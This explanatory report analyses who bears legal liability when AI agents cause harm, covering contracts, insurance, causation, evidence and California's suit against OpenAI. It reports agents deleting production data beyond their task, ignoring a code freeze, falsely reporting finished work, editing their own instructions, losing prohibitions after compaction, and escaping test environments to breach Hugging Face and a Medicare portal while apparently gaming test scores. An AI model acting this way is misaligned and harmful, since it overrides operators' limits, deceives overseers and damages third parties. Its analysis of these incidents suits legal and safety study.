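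PocketOS might still argue that Anysphere broke its promise to business customers that the product will work substantially as its documentation describes. Crane quoted documentation about guardrails against destructive commands. But proving this would gain PocketOS little, because the agreement excludes compensation for lost data, revenue and profits, and makes customers responsible for their own backups. As written, the agreement removes the liability cap if Anysphere is grossly negligent, but keeps the exclusion for lost data. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement removed both the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses in cases of gross negligence.

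The company that trained the model may have less protection than the vendor. Anysphere's warranty disclaimer extends to its AI model suppliers, but its liability cap covers only the two parties and their affiliates. If PocketOS sued Anthropic for negligence over a model it had used through Cursor, Anthropic might not be able to rely on that cap. The economic loss rule would probably protect Anthropic better.

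These disputes will seldom reach a jury like the one in *Benavides*. Anthropic and OpenAI send business disputes to arbitration, which is usually private. Anysphere requires business customers to sue in Texas, without a jury, within two years for state-law claims and one year for federal claims. Courts may therefore publish few rulings on operators' claims, even if agents often delete operators' data.

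### Where the terms stop working

PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which warns that contracts between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators". The firm adds that courts may scrutinise a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent. A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to other businesses.

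Consumers who did accept the terms have some protection, which is fairly strong in Britain. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, consumers are not bound by unfair terms, meaning those that, contrary to good faith, create a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. A business also cannot exclude its duty to perform a service with reasonable care. Consumers can claim if digital content they paid for damages their device or other digital content, and reasonable care by the trader would have prevented it. Someone whose coding agent wiped their family photographs could rely on that rule, and a $100 liability cap would have to pass the fairness test. The fairness rules apply even if the contract is governed by foreign law, provided it has a close connection with the United Kingdom. A 1993 directive sets a similar test in the EU.

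Businesses get less help. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that limits its liability for negligence, or limits liability in its own standard terms, must show that the limit was reasonable. Courts consider the parties' bargaining power and whether the company could have insured against the loss. A 12-month cap on a cheap subscription might well pass this test. But the Act may not apply, because Anthropic's contracts with British businesses come under Irish law and Anysphere's come under Texas law. Neither company can use contract terms to limit its liability when its negligence kills or injures someone outside the contract.

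American courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses, with exceptions for serious wrongdoing. California's Civil Code section 1668 stops a company from contracting out of liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v VanLaw* (2025), California's highest court held that the section also bars caps on damages for wilful injury. The rule could override Anthropic's cap, which has no stated exception for deliberate wrongdoing. But operators usually accuse vendors of carelessness, so the rule will seldom help operators.

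#### Terms that large customers can negotiate

Customers with enough bargaining power can change these terms. Under Anysphere's agreement, for instance, a signed order form overrides the standard text. Companies rarely publish the contracts they negotiate, so outsiders can't tell how often vendors accept more liability for agents.

A contract could make the customer responsible for everything an agent does within its permissions and the vendor responsible for anything outside them. PocketOS would still bear its loss under this rule, because the token allowed the deletion. The contract could instead make the vendor pay if the agent acts without an approval that the customer's settings required. That would cover the coding agent in IMDA's real case, but it would cover PocketOS only if approval had been switched on. A third option keeps the existing division of responsibility and raises the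 liability cap. At five times annual fees, a customer paying $50,000 a year could recover up to $250,000. Under any of these options, the parties need logs that show what the agent had permission to do.

### Dividing a $1 million loss

Suppose an agent costs a stranger $1 million, and the economic loss rule does not block the stranger's claim. A court assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the operator, 30 per cent to the model developer and 20 per cent to the tool vendor. The operator pays the developer $100,000 a year and the vendor $50,000, and each contract caps liability at one year's fees.

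Under separate shares, which lawyers call several liability, each defendant owes the stranger only its own percentage of the loss. Under joint liability, the stranger can collect the whole amount from any defendant, and whoever pays can then claim a contribution from the others. The caps cannot reduce what the stranger receives, but they may reduce those contributions. In the capped rows, the stranger collects everything from the operator.

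| Situation | Operator pays | Developer pays | Vendor pays | Stranger's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares, with or without caps | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Joint liability, no caps | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Joint liability, caps apply | $850,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Operator insolvent, separate shares | $0 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
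| Operator insolvent, joint liability | $0 | $600,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Vendor insolvent, separate shares | $500,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Vendor insolvent, joint liability, no caps | $625,000 | $375,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Vendor insolvent, joint liability, caps apply | $900,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |

The caps cost the operator $350,000 when everyone is solvent, although its share of the fault has not changed. The stranger may well sue only the operator, which is easier to identify than the developer and vendor of its software. The operator should then try to bring both companies into the case, though a cap could still limit what it recovers from them.

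A cap's wording determines whether it covers contribution claims. Anthropic's cap applies to damages "arising out of or related to these Terms", including damages for negligence. Anysphere's applies to liability "under this Agreement", and an operator could argue that a contribution claim comes from the general law and so falls outside the cap. An indemnity can cost the operator more than a cap. If the operator had promised to cover the vendor as Replit's customers do, it could pay $700,000 even if liability were split into separate shares.

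Which system applies depends on where the stranger sues. English courts generally hold each wrongdoer liable for the whole of a single loss. California does the same for financial losses, but for harms such as pain and suffering each defendant owes only its own share. In Texas, a defendant normally becomes jointly liable only if its share of the fault is more than 50 per cent. The operator in this example, at 50 per cent, would owe $500,000 in Texas, but at 51 per cent it could be liable for the full $1 million.

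If the $1 million were instead the operator's own loss, it could claim $500,000 from the other two under comparative fault. The caps would reduce that to $150,000, and if the loss were deleted data, exclusions like Anysphere's could reduce it to zero.

### Purchases the agent should not have made

An operator usually has to honour a purchase its agent makes, but a bank must refund some payments the customer did not authorise. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E set the rules for debit cards and bank transfers. A consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. But a payment counts as authorised if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The regulation's official commentary applies this rule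 even when the person exceeds the consumer's instructions.

The fact that an AI agent is not a person probably does not help the consumer, because if the agent is only a tool, the consumer made the payment. Having a court treat the agent like a person probably would not help either, because the consumer gave it the card.

A separate rule limits a credit cardholder's liability to $50, but only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v PHH Aviation* (1991), an airline gave a fuel card to a man managing one of its aircraft and restricted which flights he could use it for. He charged nearly $90,000 of fuel for other flights. A federal appeals court held that the airline had to pay, because handing over the card had given him apparent authority. An AI agent with a saved card and an instruction to "spend no more than $500" is in much the same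 position.

Consumers have a better argument if a criminal hijacks the agent, for example by hiding instructions on a web page. Regulation E's commentary treats a payment as unauthorised when someone obtains the means of access by fraud. The bank could reply that the criminal never held the card and that the consumer's own agent made the payment.

In the EU and Britain, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank has to prove this, and a record that someone used the right credentials is not necessarily enough. If Alice approves a payment in her banking app, she has authorised it, even if she misreads the amount. If her AI agent pays with a stored card and she does not approve the payment, she can argue that she never consented. The bank might answer that she consented by giving the agent the card, or that she was grossly negligent with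 her security details, which could leave her with the whole loss.

European and British rules require two forms of identification for most online payments, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and link the approval to a particular amount and payee. If the bank did not require this check, the customer generally bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently. A customer who lets her agent read her one-time codes gives up much of this protection.

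Sometimes it is easier to cancel the purchase. Consumers in the EU and Britain can cancel most online purchases from a business within 14 days without giving a reason, but not a hotel room booked for particular dates. Americans have no general right to do this and depend largely on the seller's returns policy.

Vendors have avoided taking on the risk. OpenAI makes users responsible for their agents' transactions and tells them to report errors promptly to their bank. The bank may respond that the payment was authorised. In May 2026, AWS added terms for a preview service that carries payment messages between agents, digital wallets and sellers. According to ConductAtlas, developers who use the service accept full liability for transactions and disputes.

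Visa and Mastercard both announced agent-payment schemes in April 2025. Their systems replace the card number with a token that works only for a particular agent and within limits the cardholder sets. Google followed in September with a protocol in which the user digitally signs either a particular basket of goods or a set of conditions for buying later. These schemes enforce the user's spending limit, so an agent with a $500 limit cannot complete an $800 purchase. They do not change the law on refunds. If the agent buys the wrong thing for $400, the signed limit gives the bank better evidence that the customer authorised the purchase.

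### What insurers exclude and what they sell

An operator's existing insurance may not cover these losses, though many operators would expect it to. A business's general liability policy typically pays for injuries to other people and damage to their property. Standard American policies have long excluded electronic data from "property", so they were unlikely to cover a deleted database even before insurers worried about AI.

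Insurers can now exclude more AI-related harms from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI. If the clinic in the earlier example had a policy with this exclusion, its insurer could refuse to pay the patient who became ill. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies covering directors' decisions and professional mistakes.

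Cyber insurance is a closer match, but many of its terms concern intruders. The PocketOS agent used a valid token from inside the company's own systems, so an insurer could deny that a break-in occurred. Some policies also cover accidental system failures, and an operator would need that coverage.

Clyde & Co's warning about linked errors helps to explain the insurers' caution. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $500,000 loss in a year, so it expects to pay $5 million a year. If the losses are independent, it has less than a 0.2 per cent chance of paying more than $10 million in a year. If the same model update would cause all the losses, it has a 1 per cent chance of paying $500 million. The average cost is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second.

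Specialist companies have begun to sell cover for AI failures. In April 2025, Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla first assesses the system to set a baseline for later results. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly that July, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. Both reward operators and vendors for testing an agent before it runs. They suit a customer-service agent with a measurable error rate better than a coding agent that might make one disastrous deletion.

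After compensating an operator, an insurer can usually take over the operator's claim against the vendor. The same cap and exclusions still apply to that claim, so the vendor may not have to pay.

An operator can also lose its cover by giving the insurer inaccurate information. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, alleging that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The company agreed to the cancellation. An operator could face the same argument after a loss if it stated on its application that a person approves every deletion, then later let its engineers turn on automatic approval.

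## How can anyone prove whether a misconfiguration or the agent's choice caused the harm?

Before an insurer can recover a payment from a vendor, or a court can divide a loss, somebody has to establish what caused the loss. Usually a person set the agent up wrongly and the agent also did something it should not have done, though companies tend to present these as competing explanations. If an agent uses a broad permission to delete a database, the loss would not have happened without both the permission and the agent's action, so each passes the but-for test of causation. Proof of a misconfigured role therefore shows that the role was a cause of the Kiro outage, but it does not support Amazon's further claim that AI was not a cause.

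### Four tests

Investigators can still ask how much each cause mattered. Amazon argues that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This argument is stronger than its critics allow, because a role that lets its holder destroy a live system is dangerous whoever holds it. In February 2017 an AWS engineer mistyped part of a routine command and removed far more servers than intended, disrupting Amazon's S3 storage service for about four hours. Narrower permissions protect against typing errors, faulty scripts and agents, whereas a better agent addresses only the last of these. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

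Railway made a similar point about PocketOS. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway's system responded to the agent as it would have to an automated deployment job. But Amazon's argument is only about what could happen. A script holding PocketOS's token would have deleted the database only if somebody had written a deletion into it. A script for managing web addresses might have held the same token for years without touching the storage. After the engineer's mistake in 2017, Amazon changed the tool itself so that it removed servers more slowly and could not go below a safe minimum.

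Gizmodo replied to Amazon that a person could have made the same error, but an agent actually made it. A fuller reply is to compare the agent with a competent engineer who has the same task and access. The comparison is fairly clear for PocketOS. Most engineers would respond to a mismatched credential by looking for the right one or asking a colleague, and few would take a key from an unrelated file and use it to delete storage, as the agent did. Abdelwahab's own account supports this. He wrote that people know why they are running a command and that production differs from staging, while agents often do not.

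Nobody outside Amazon can make this comparison properly for Kiro, because the company has not said what the engineers asked the agent to fix. Rebuilding the environment might have been sensible if it was badly broken, but a competent engineer would be unlikely to fix a small fault in a way that interrupted the service for 13 hours.

An operator's best evidence against an agent is that it disobeyed a clear instruction, as Replit's did during the code freeze. PocketOS's case is weaker than Crane suggests, because the rule its agent quoted covered only git commands. The agent also admitted that "you never asked me to delete anything", but going beyond a task is different from disobeying an order. No instruction to Kiro is public, and if an engineer approved the deletion when Kiro asked, Kiro did not disobey anyone.

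It also matters whether the permission was meant to cover the act or merely made it possible. A hotel cleaner's master key opens every room, but the hotel has not authorised her to take guests' belongings. PocketOS created its token to manage web addresses and says it did not know that the token could delete storage. Kiro's case is similar, since Amazon described "broader permissions than expected". If nobody expected the role to allow a deletion, nobody chose to leave that decision to the agent. If the engineers had instead given Kiro a role designed for rebuilding environments, deciding when to rebuild would have been part of its job, and the deletion would look much more like Amazon's own decision.

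### Replaying the run

An experiment can make some of these comparisons less speculative. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's data, and an expert recreates the situation on a test system with the same files and instructions. The expert runs the task 100 times in each of three setups. The results in this example are invented.

| Permissions | Model | Runs in which the agent deletes data |
|---|---|---|
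| Broad | Original | 4 of 100 |
| Narrow | Original | 0 of 100 |
| Broad | More cautious | 0 of 100 |

The vendor will point out that narrow permissions would have prevented the loss, and the operator will answer that a more cautious model would have too. Both are right, so each factor passes the but-for test and the replay does not identify a single cause. It gives a court grounds for dividing the loss, but no percentages. Since either change removes all of the risk, each factor would be assigned 100 per cent of it, and the shares would add up to 200 per cent.

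The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides such a joint effect by averaging what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. If narrow permissions and a cautious model together would also produce no deletions, the first factor introduced adds nothing and the second adds all four percentage points. Each factor therefore averages two points, or half the effect. This equal split ignores fault, so it would be the same if the operator had disregarded three warnings.

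American courts also consider fault. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the American Law Institute's factors for dividing responsibility, which are the nature of each party's risky conduct and the strength of its causal connection to the harm. In the example, the operator's share should rise if it could have narrowed the permission in ten minutes. The vendor's share should rise if its tests had revealed the 4 per cent deletion rate and it still sold the agent for work on live systems.

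The two zeros in the table are not equally reliable. If the narrow permission makes deletion technically impossible, one run is enough to prove it. The cautious model's zero may be due to chance. A model that deletes data in 3 per cent of runs would still complete 100 runs without a deletion about one time in twenty, so the vendor's lawyers would be right to ask for more runs.

### How long runs add further causes

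A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the record of a long run approaches that limit, the software around the model usually has a model summarize it, discards the original and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction, and it can remove instructions that the user thinks are still in force.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this with an agent reviewing an email inbox. They told it to suggest deletions but not to act until the user approved. In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a neutral message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the sessions.

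The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8 per cent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 per cent). The missing instruction was therefore probably a cause in most of the 30 sessions with deletions. However, when the researchers repeated the instruction just after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the model's own tendencies mattered too. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an older open-weight model from OpenAI, and stronger models may more reliably follow an instruction they still have.

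Stronger models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. The operator may not notice the loss, because the work can still go well.

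An agent that breaks a rule it was given four hours earlier may therefore no longer have had the rule in its context. The user gave the right instruction, and the model might have followed it if the software had preserved it. The tool vendor usually supplies the software that manages compaction, so the vendor would bear most of the responsibility for that failure. Wang and colleagues also built a fix that stores such instructions separately from the summary, and it preserved more than 90 per cent of them in their controlled tests. A claimant could propose this fix as a reasonable alternative design. The vendor would reply that the operator should have used a permission, which compaction cannot remove.

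Agents can also change their own settings. In the two-week test by Shapira and colleagues, agents could edit the files that held their operating instructions. Someone who was not an agent's owner got it to store a link to a set of rules that outsiders could edit, and the agent then shared the link with a second agent unprompted. If an agent loosens a restriction on Monday and deletes data on Thursday, Thursday's settings will show a misconfiguration that no person chose. Someone still decided to let the agent edit its settings, and the operator and the vendor may both have had a part in that decision.

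Delegation adds more steps. Mukherjee and Chang describe a user who asks for a report on market trends. The agent creates subordinate agents to gather material, and they copy protected work on a large scale. The user never mentioned copying and may not know the other agents exist. A restriction can be lost each time one agent restates the task for another, as it can in a summary.

Sometimes one company's software makes another's mistake worse. Abdelwahab wrote that the PocketOS deletion made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website, and Railway did not restore the data until Sunday. Some of Saturday's trouble at the car-rental counters therefore came from the slow recovery, which neither the agent's choice nor PocketOS's token fully explains.

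### What the records can prove

To apply the four tests or replay a run, an investigator needs four kinds of record:

- the action log, showing each command, its time, the credential it used and the response;
- the prompts, including the vendor's hidden instructions and any summaries written during the run;
- the permission records, showing what each credential allowed at the time and who or what had changed it;
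- the exact version of the model and of the software around it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) proposes an auditable record that traces the source data through each decision to the action and its effects, with a separate entry whenever one agent passes work to another. An investigator could use this record to find where a restriction disappeared. The operator and its vendors would have to set it up before the run, because nobody can reliably reconstruct an unrecorded handoff afterwards.

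Even with complete records, an expert may not be able to reproduce the event, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. A vendor that replays an incident a few times and finds nothing wrong has therefore proved very little. In the invented example, a single replay would have a 96 per cent chance of showing no deletion, and the expert would need 74 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. For an action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the expert would need about 30,000 runs.

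The model may also be unavailable, because developers sometimes withdraw old models before a lawsuit reaches trial, and a newer version may behave differently. Anthropic has promised to preserve its publicly released models, so a court might be able to order a replay, but a claimant would still need the company's cooperation to run it.

The defendant often holds the best evidence. Amazon wrote an internal review of the Kiro outage, according to The Decoder, but outsiders know of it only through press reports. Companies can also edit such documents. According to Fortune (2026), somebody removed a reference to AI from an Amazon document about a different set of incidents. In the *Benavides* case, an expert for the claimants recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find.

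Courts have some remedies when evidence is missing or withheld. If a party destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, an American federal judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party. In some product liability claims, though not those brought by businesses, EU courts will be able to order disclosure of evidence and presume that the product was defective. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

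An agent's own explanation, such as the PocketOS confession, is the weakest evidence. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, agents sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not finished, and one announced that it had deleted a secret that was still recoverable. Investigators can still use such statements to decide what to look for. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume, and the action log would show whether it ran any command to find out.

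### When the event itself is evidence

Claimants can sometimes do without most of these records. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. The English court let him rely on the accident itself as evidence that the flour dealer had been careless. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In its traditional form, the claimant must show that such accidents do not normally happen without carelessness and that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. The defendant can still offer an innocent explanation.

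Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts could reason this way about AI. If an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, she said, a court may infer fault without examining the underlying data. Such an inference could help claimants a great deal if, as Ryan Calo of the University of Washington expects, American courts keep requiring them to prove negligence.

The red light is an easy example because the rule is clear and one company may control the whole car. Both conditions are harder to meet with agents. Even careful operators will have some destructive mistakes over long runs, so a deletion is weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel. Control may also be divided, as it was among the four companies in the PocketOS case.

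In *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944), California's highest court relaxed the control requirement for a patient who woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. It let him call on all the doctors and nurses involved to explain what happened. A stranger harmed by several companies' software is in a similar position, but courts have seldom applied the case beyond medicine.

Operators would find the inference harder to use against their own vendors, because their own settings might explain the loss. American product law may help them more. Under the 1998 Restatement, a court can infer a defect from an event that ordinarily results from one, if other causes were not solely responsible. Giving the agent broad permissions would therefore not defeat the inference if the agent's design was also a cause. The operator would still have to persuade the court that agents are products and that a deletion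 of this kind ordinarily results from a defect. The economic loss rule could also block the claim.

### Proposals for tracing responsibility

Burgess would hold every party responsible for its part, by the same reasoning that makes a vendor responsible for acting on a model's reply. Railway would be responsible for accepting the deletion command, and the agent's owner would be ultimately responsible for the agent. This rule is quick to apply, but it assigns responsibility by each party's place in the chain, so it treats an owner who restricted every permission the same as one who restricted none. Burgess accepts that negligence could change how responsibility is divided, and expects a compromise more often than a finding that one party is to blame.

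Mukherjee and Chang propose "operational agency", under which a court would examine three features of an AI system as evidence about the conduct of the people behind it. The goals built into the system would be evidence of its makers' purpose, its ability to predict outcomes would show what they should have foreseen, and its safeguards would show how much care they took. The court would then draw a diagram with arrows from each person and company to the agents they influenced, and rate each influence as heavy, moderate or light.

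The diagram for PocketOS would include Anthropic's training, Cursor's guardrails, Railway's token design and PocketOS's own storage of the token, so none of these companies could leave its own part out of its account. The proposal also handles delegation sensibly, because an innocent user's share falls further if the vendor's design hid the subordinate agents.

A diagram cannot settle the argument over Kiro. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that their framework does not address factual causation, and they leave the judge or jury to decide how much weight each arrow in the diagram gets. Amazon and its critics could draw the same arrows and still disagree about their weights.

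Mukherjee and Chang treat logs as evidence of foresight. If an agent's log contained repeated warnings of a danger and the developer ignored them, it seems fair to treat the developer as having known. But a developer could then protect itself by recording fewer warnings, unless the law also required it to keep adequate logs. Where nobody could have foreseen the agent's behaviour and the safeguards were reasonable, Mukherjee and Chang would find no one at fault, even if the records clearly showed the cause.

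## Who is liable when no person intended the agent's act?

An agent may do something that people could have foreseen but none of them wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI had trained the model, set up the agents and started the test, so it was both the model developer and the operator. It had no customer to blame for a bad instruction or a broad permission. If a person made a mistake, that person probably worked for OpenAI, which would usually be vicariously liable for an employee's carelessness.

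### Agents that got out of tests

METR investigated the Hugging Face incident in August and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. Nobody appears to have told them to attack anyone.

*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government learned of it only in September. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also breached other organisations during tests. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic later disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip.

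Victims cannot sue over break-ins they do not know about. On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and to fix any harm.

Product liability may not help these victims, because strict liability generally applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and an experimental model on a company's own computers is neither sold nor distributed. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the July model as one that OpenAI "released", while California describes an internal experiment.

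### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. No court has yet tested its allegations.

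The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about how it tested them. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint alleges that OpenAI instead broke its own internal policies and ran the experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

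The deception claim almost entirely avoids the problem of intent, because a court would compare what OpenAI's people said with what they did. The agents' reasons for attacking Hugging Face would hardly matter. A public prosecutor has to prove only that the statements were likely to deceive, not that any customer relied on them. OpenAI could respond that some of the statements described aims, which are harder to prove false.

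A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people, such as a polluted river or a blocked road. Whoever creates one can be liable even if they meant no harm. In *People v ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held three companies liable for lead paint in older houses because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing that it was hazardous. That precedent may explain why Bonta repeatedly alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

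The state also needs a continuing danger for the court to end, and the Hugging Face attack is over. Bonta therefore points to similar attacks discovered later, including one on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and alleges that OpenAI is now developing far more capable models. He also alleges that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is relevant to whether the danger continues, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or how serious each case was.

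Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioids, partly because doing so would turn nuisance into a general law on dangerous products. OpenAI could make a similar argument against applying it to software testing.

#### Why California calls the attack foreseeable

The complaint dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It supports this with several alleged facts:

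- OpenAI knew that its models had advanced hacking abilities and often took destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task.
- It deliberately omitted or removed safeguards during testing that it included in its public models.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other parties' resources.
- By its own account, it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

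California alleges both that the models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was predictable. These allegations can be consistent, although OpenAI's lawyers will probably call them contradictory, because the law generally requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test, so hacking was the most obvious risk if the test environment failed to contain the agents, even if nobody could have predicted the target or the method. In July, OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". Its scale may well have been unprecedented, but that helps the company only if the kind of harm was also new.

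The allegation about earlier signs is the most serious. OpenAI may have been careless if staff missed them, but if staff saw them and let the tests continue, they knew of an actual escape, which is much worse than knowing that escapes sometimes happen. California wrote "ignored or missed" in its complaint, so it has not committed to either version.

California objects to the word "rogue" because it draws attention to the agents and away from the people who decided how to test them. Ferguson similarly said that supposedly uncontrolled systems had turned out to be following instructions. California does not need to go that far, because it can accept that the agents did something nobody wanted and still blame the decision to test them that way. AB 316 supports this approach by barring the defence that AI autonomously caused the harm. But the ban covers harm "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI could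 dispute whether the state itself suffered any.

The way companies restrain test models may also count against OpenAI. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor these models, or on prompts to restrain them. Prompts are only instructions, so a company that would tell its customers to set proper permissions will find it hard to defend relying on them in its own tests.

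#### What California wants

Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants a court order against unfair practices, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

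The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each time a misleading statement reached a customer, the total could be enormous. In *People v Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting some 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. The claims over OpenAI's statements may therefore be worth far more than those over its agents' actions.

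Hugging Face may recover little from California's suit against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release announcing the suit, argues that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. But restitution under the Unfair Competition Law generally returns money that the defendant gained through the unfair practice. OpenAI never received the money Hugging Face spent investigating and repairing its systems, so Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own suit to recover it.

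#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since July the company had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying such behaviour. In a statement to CNBC, which Smalley quotes, the company said it had notified the affected organisations. It promised to keep working with the Attorney General's office. But Bonta alleges that it answered his subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted messages.

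The claim that every laboratory has this problem could hurt OpenAI as well as help it. If the whole industry knew that agents escape from tests, OpenAI could hardly claim that it didn't know. Common practice is some evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The new safeguards may persuade a judge that California needs a narrower order, but they cannot show that OpenAI was careful in July.

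A week after he sued, Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so the case had barely begun by early December.

### Why hacking law fits poorly

Paul Ohm told the Senate hearing on rogue agents that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on OpenAI's summer, the result would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). American companies can be criminally liable for crimes that employees commit at work and at least partly for the company's benefit. Software cannot commit a crime, so when an agent does the same thing, there is no crime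 to attribute to the company.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Some of its offences require only recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors are expected to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known that agents were inside Hugging Face's systems until Hugging Face reported it. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present law. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and Australia's Criminal Code have similar requirements, so the Medicare incident would raise the same difficulty in Australia.

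Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this, and that the claim fails once such incidents have been repeated. This is a good argument that later companies were reckless. It is weaker under the CFAA, because knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from knowing that one is breaking into a particular computer now. A prosecutor might do better with wilful blindness, which American courts treat as knowledge, but would have to prove that staff believed a break-in was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out.

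Ayres and Balkin's presumption that programs intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions would, in theory, supply the intent that no person had. But American judges read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour and are unlikely to send someone to prison on a presumption about what software intended.

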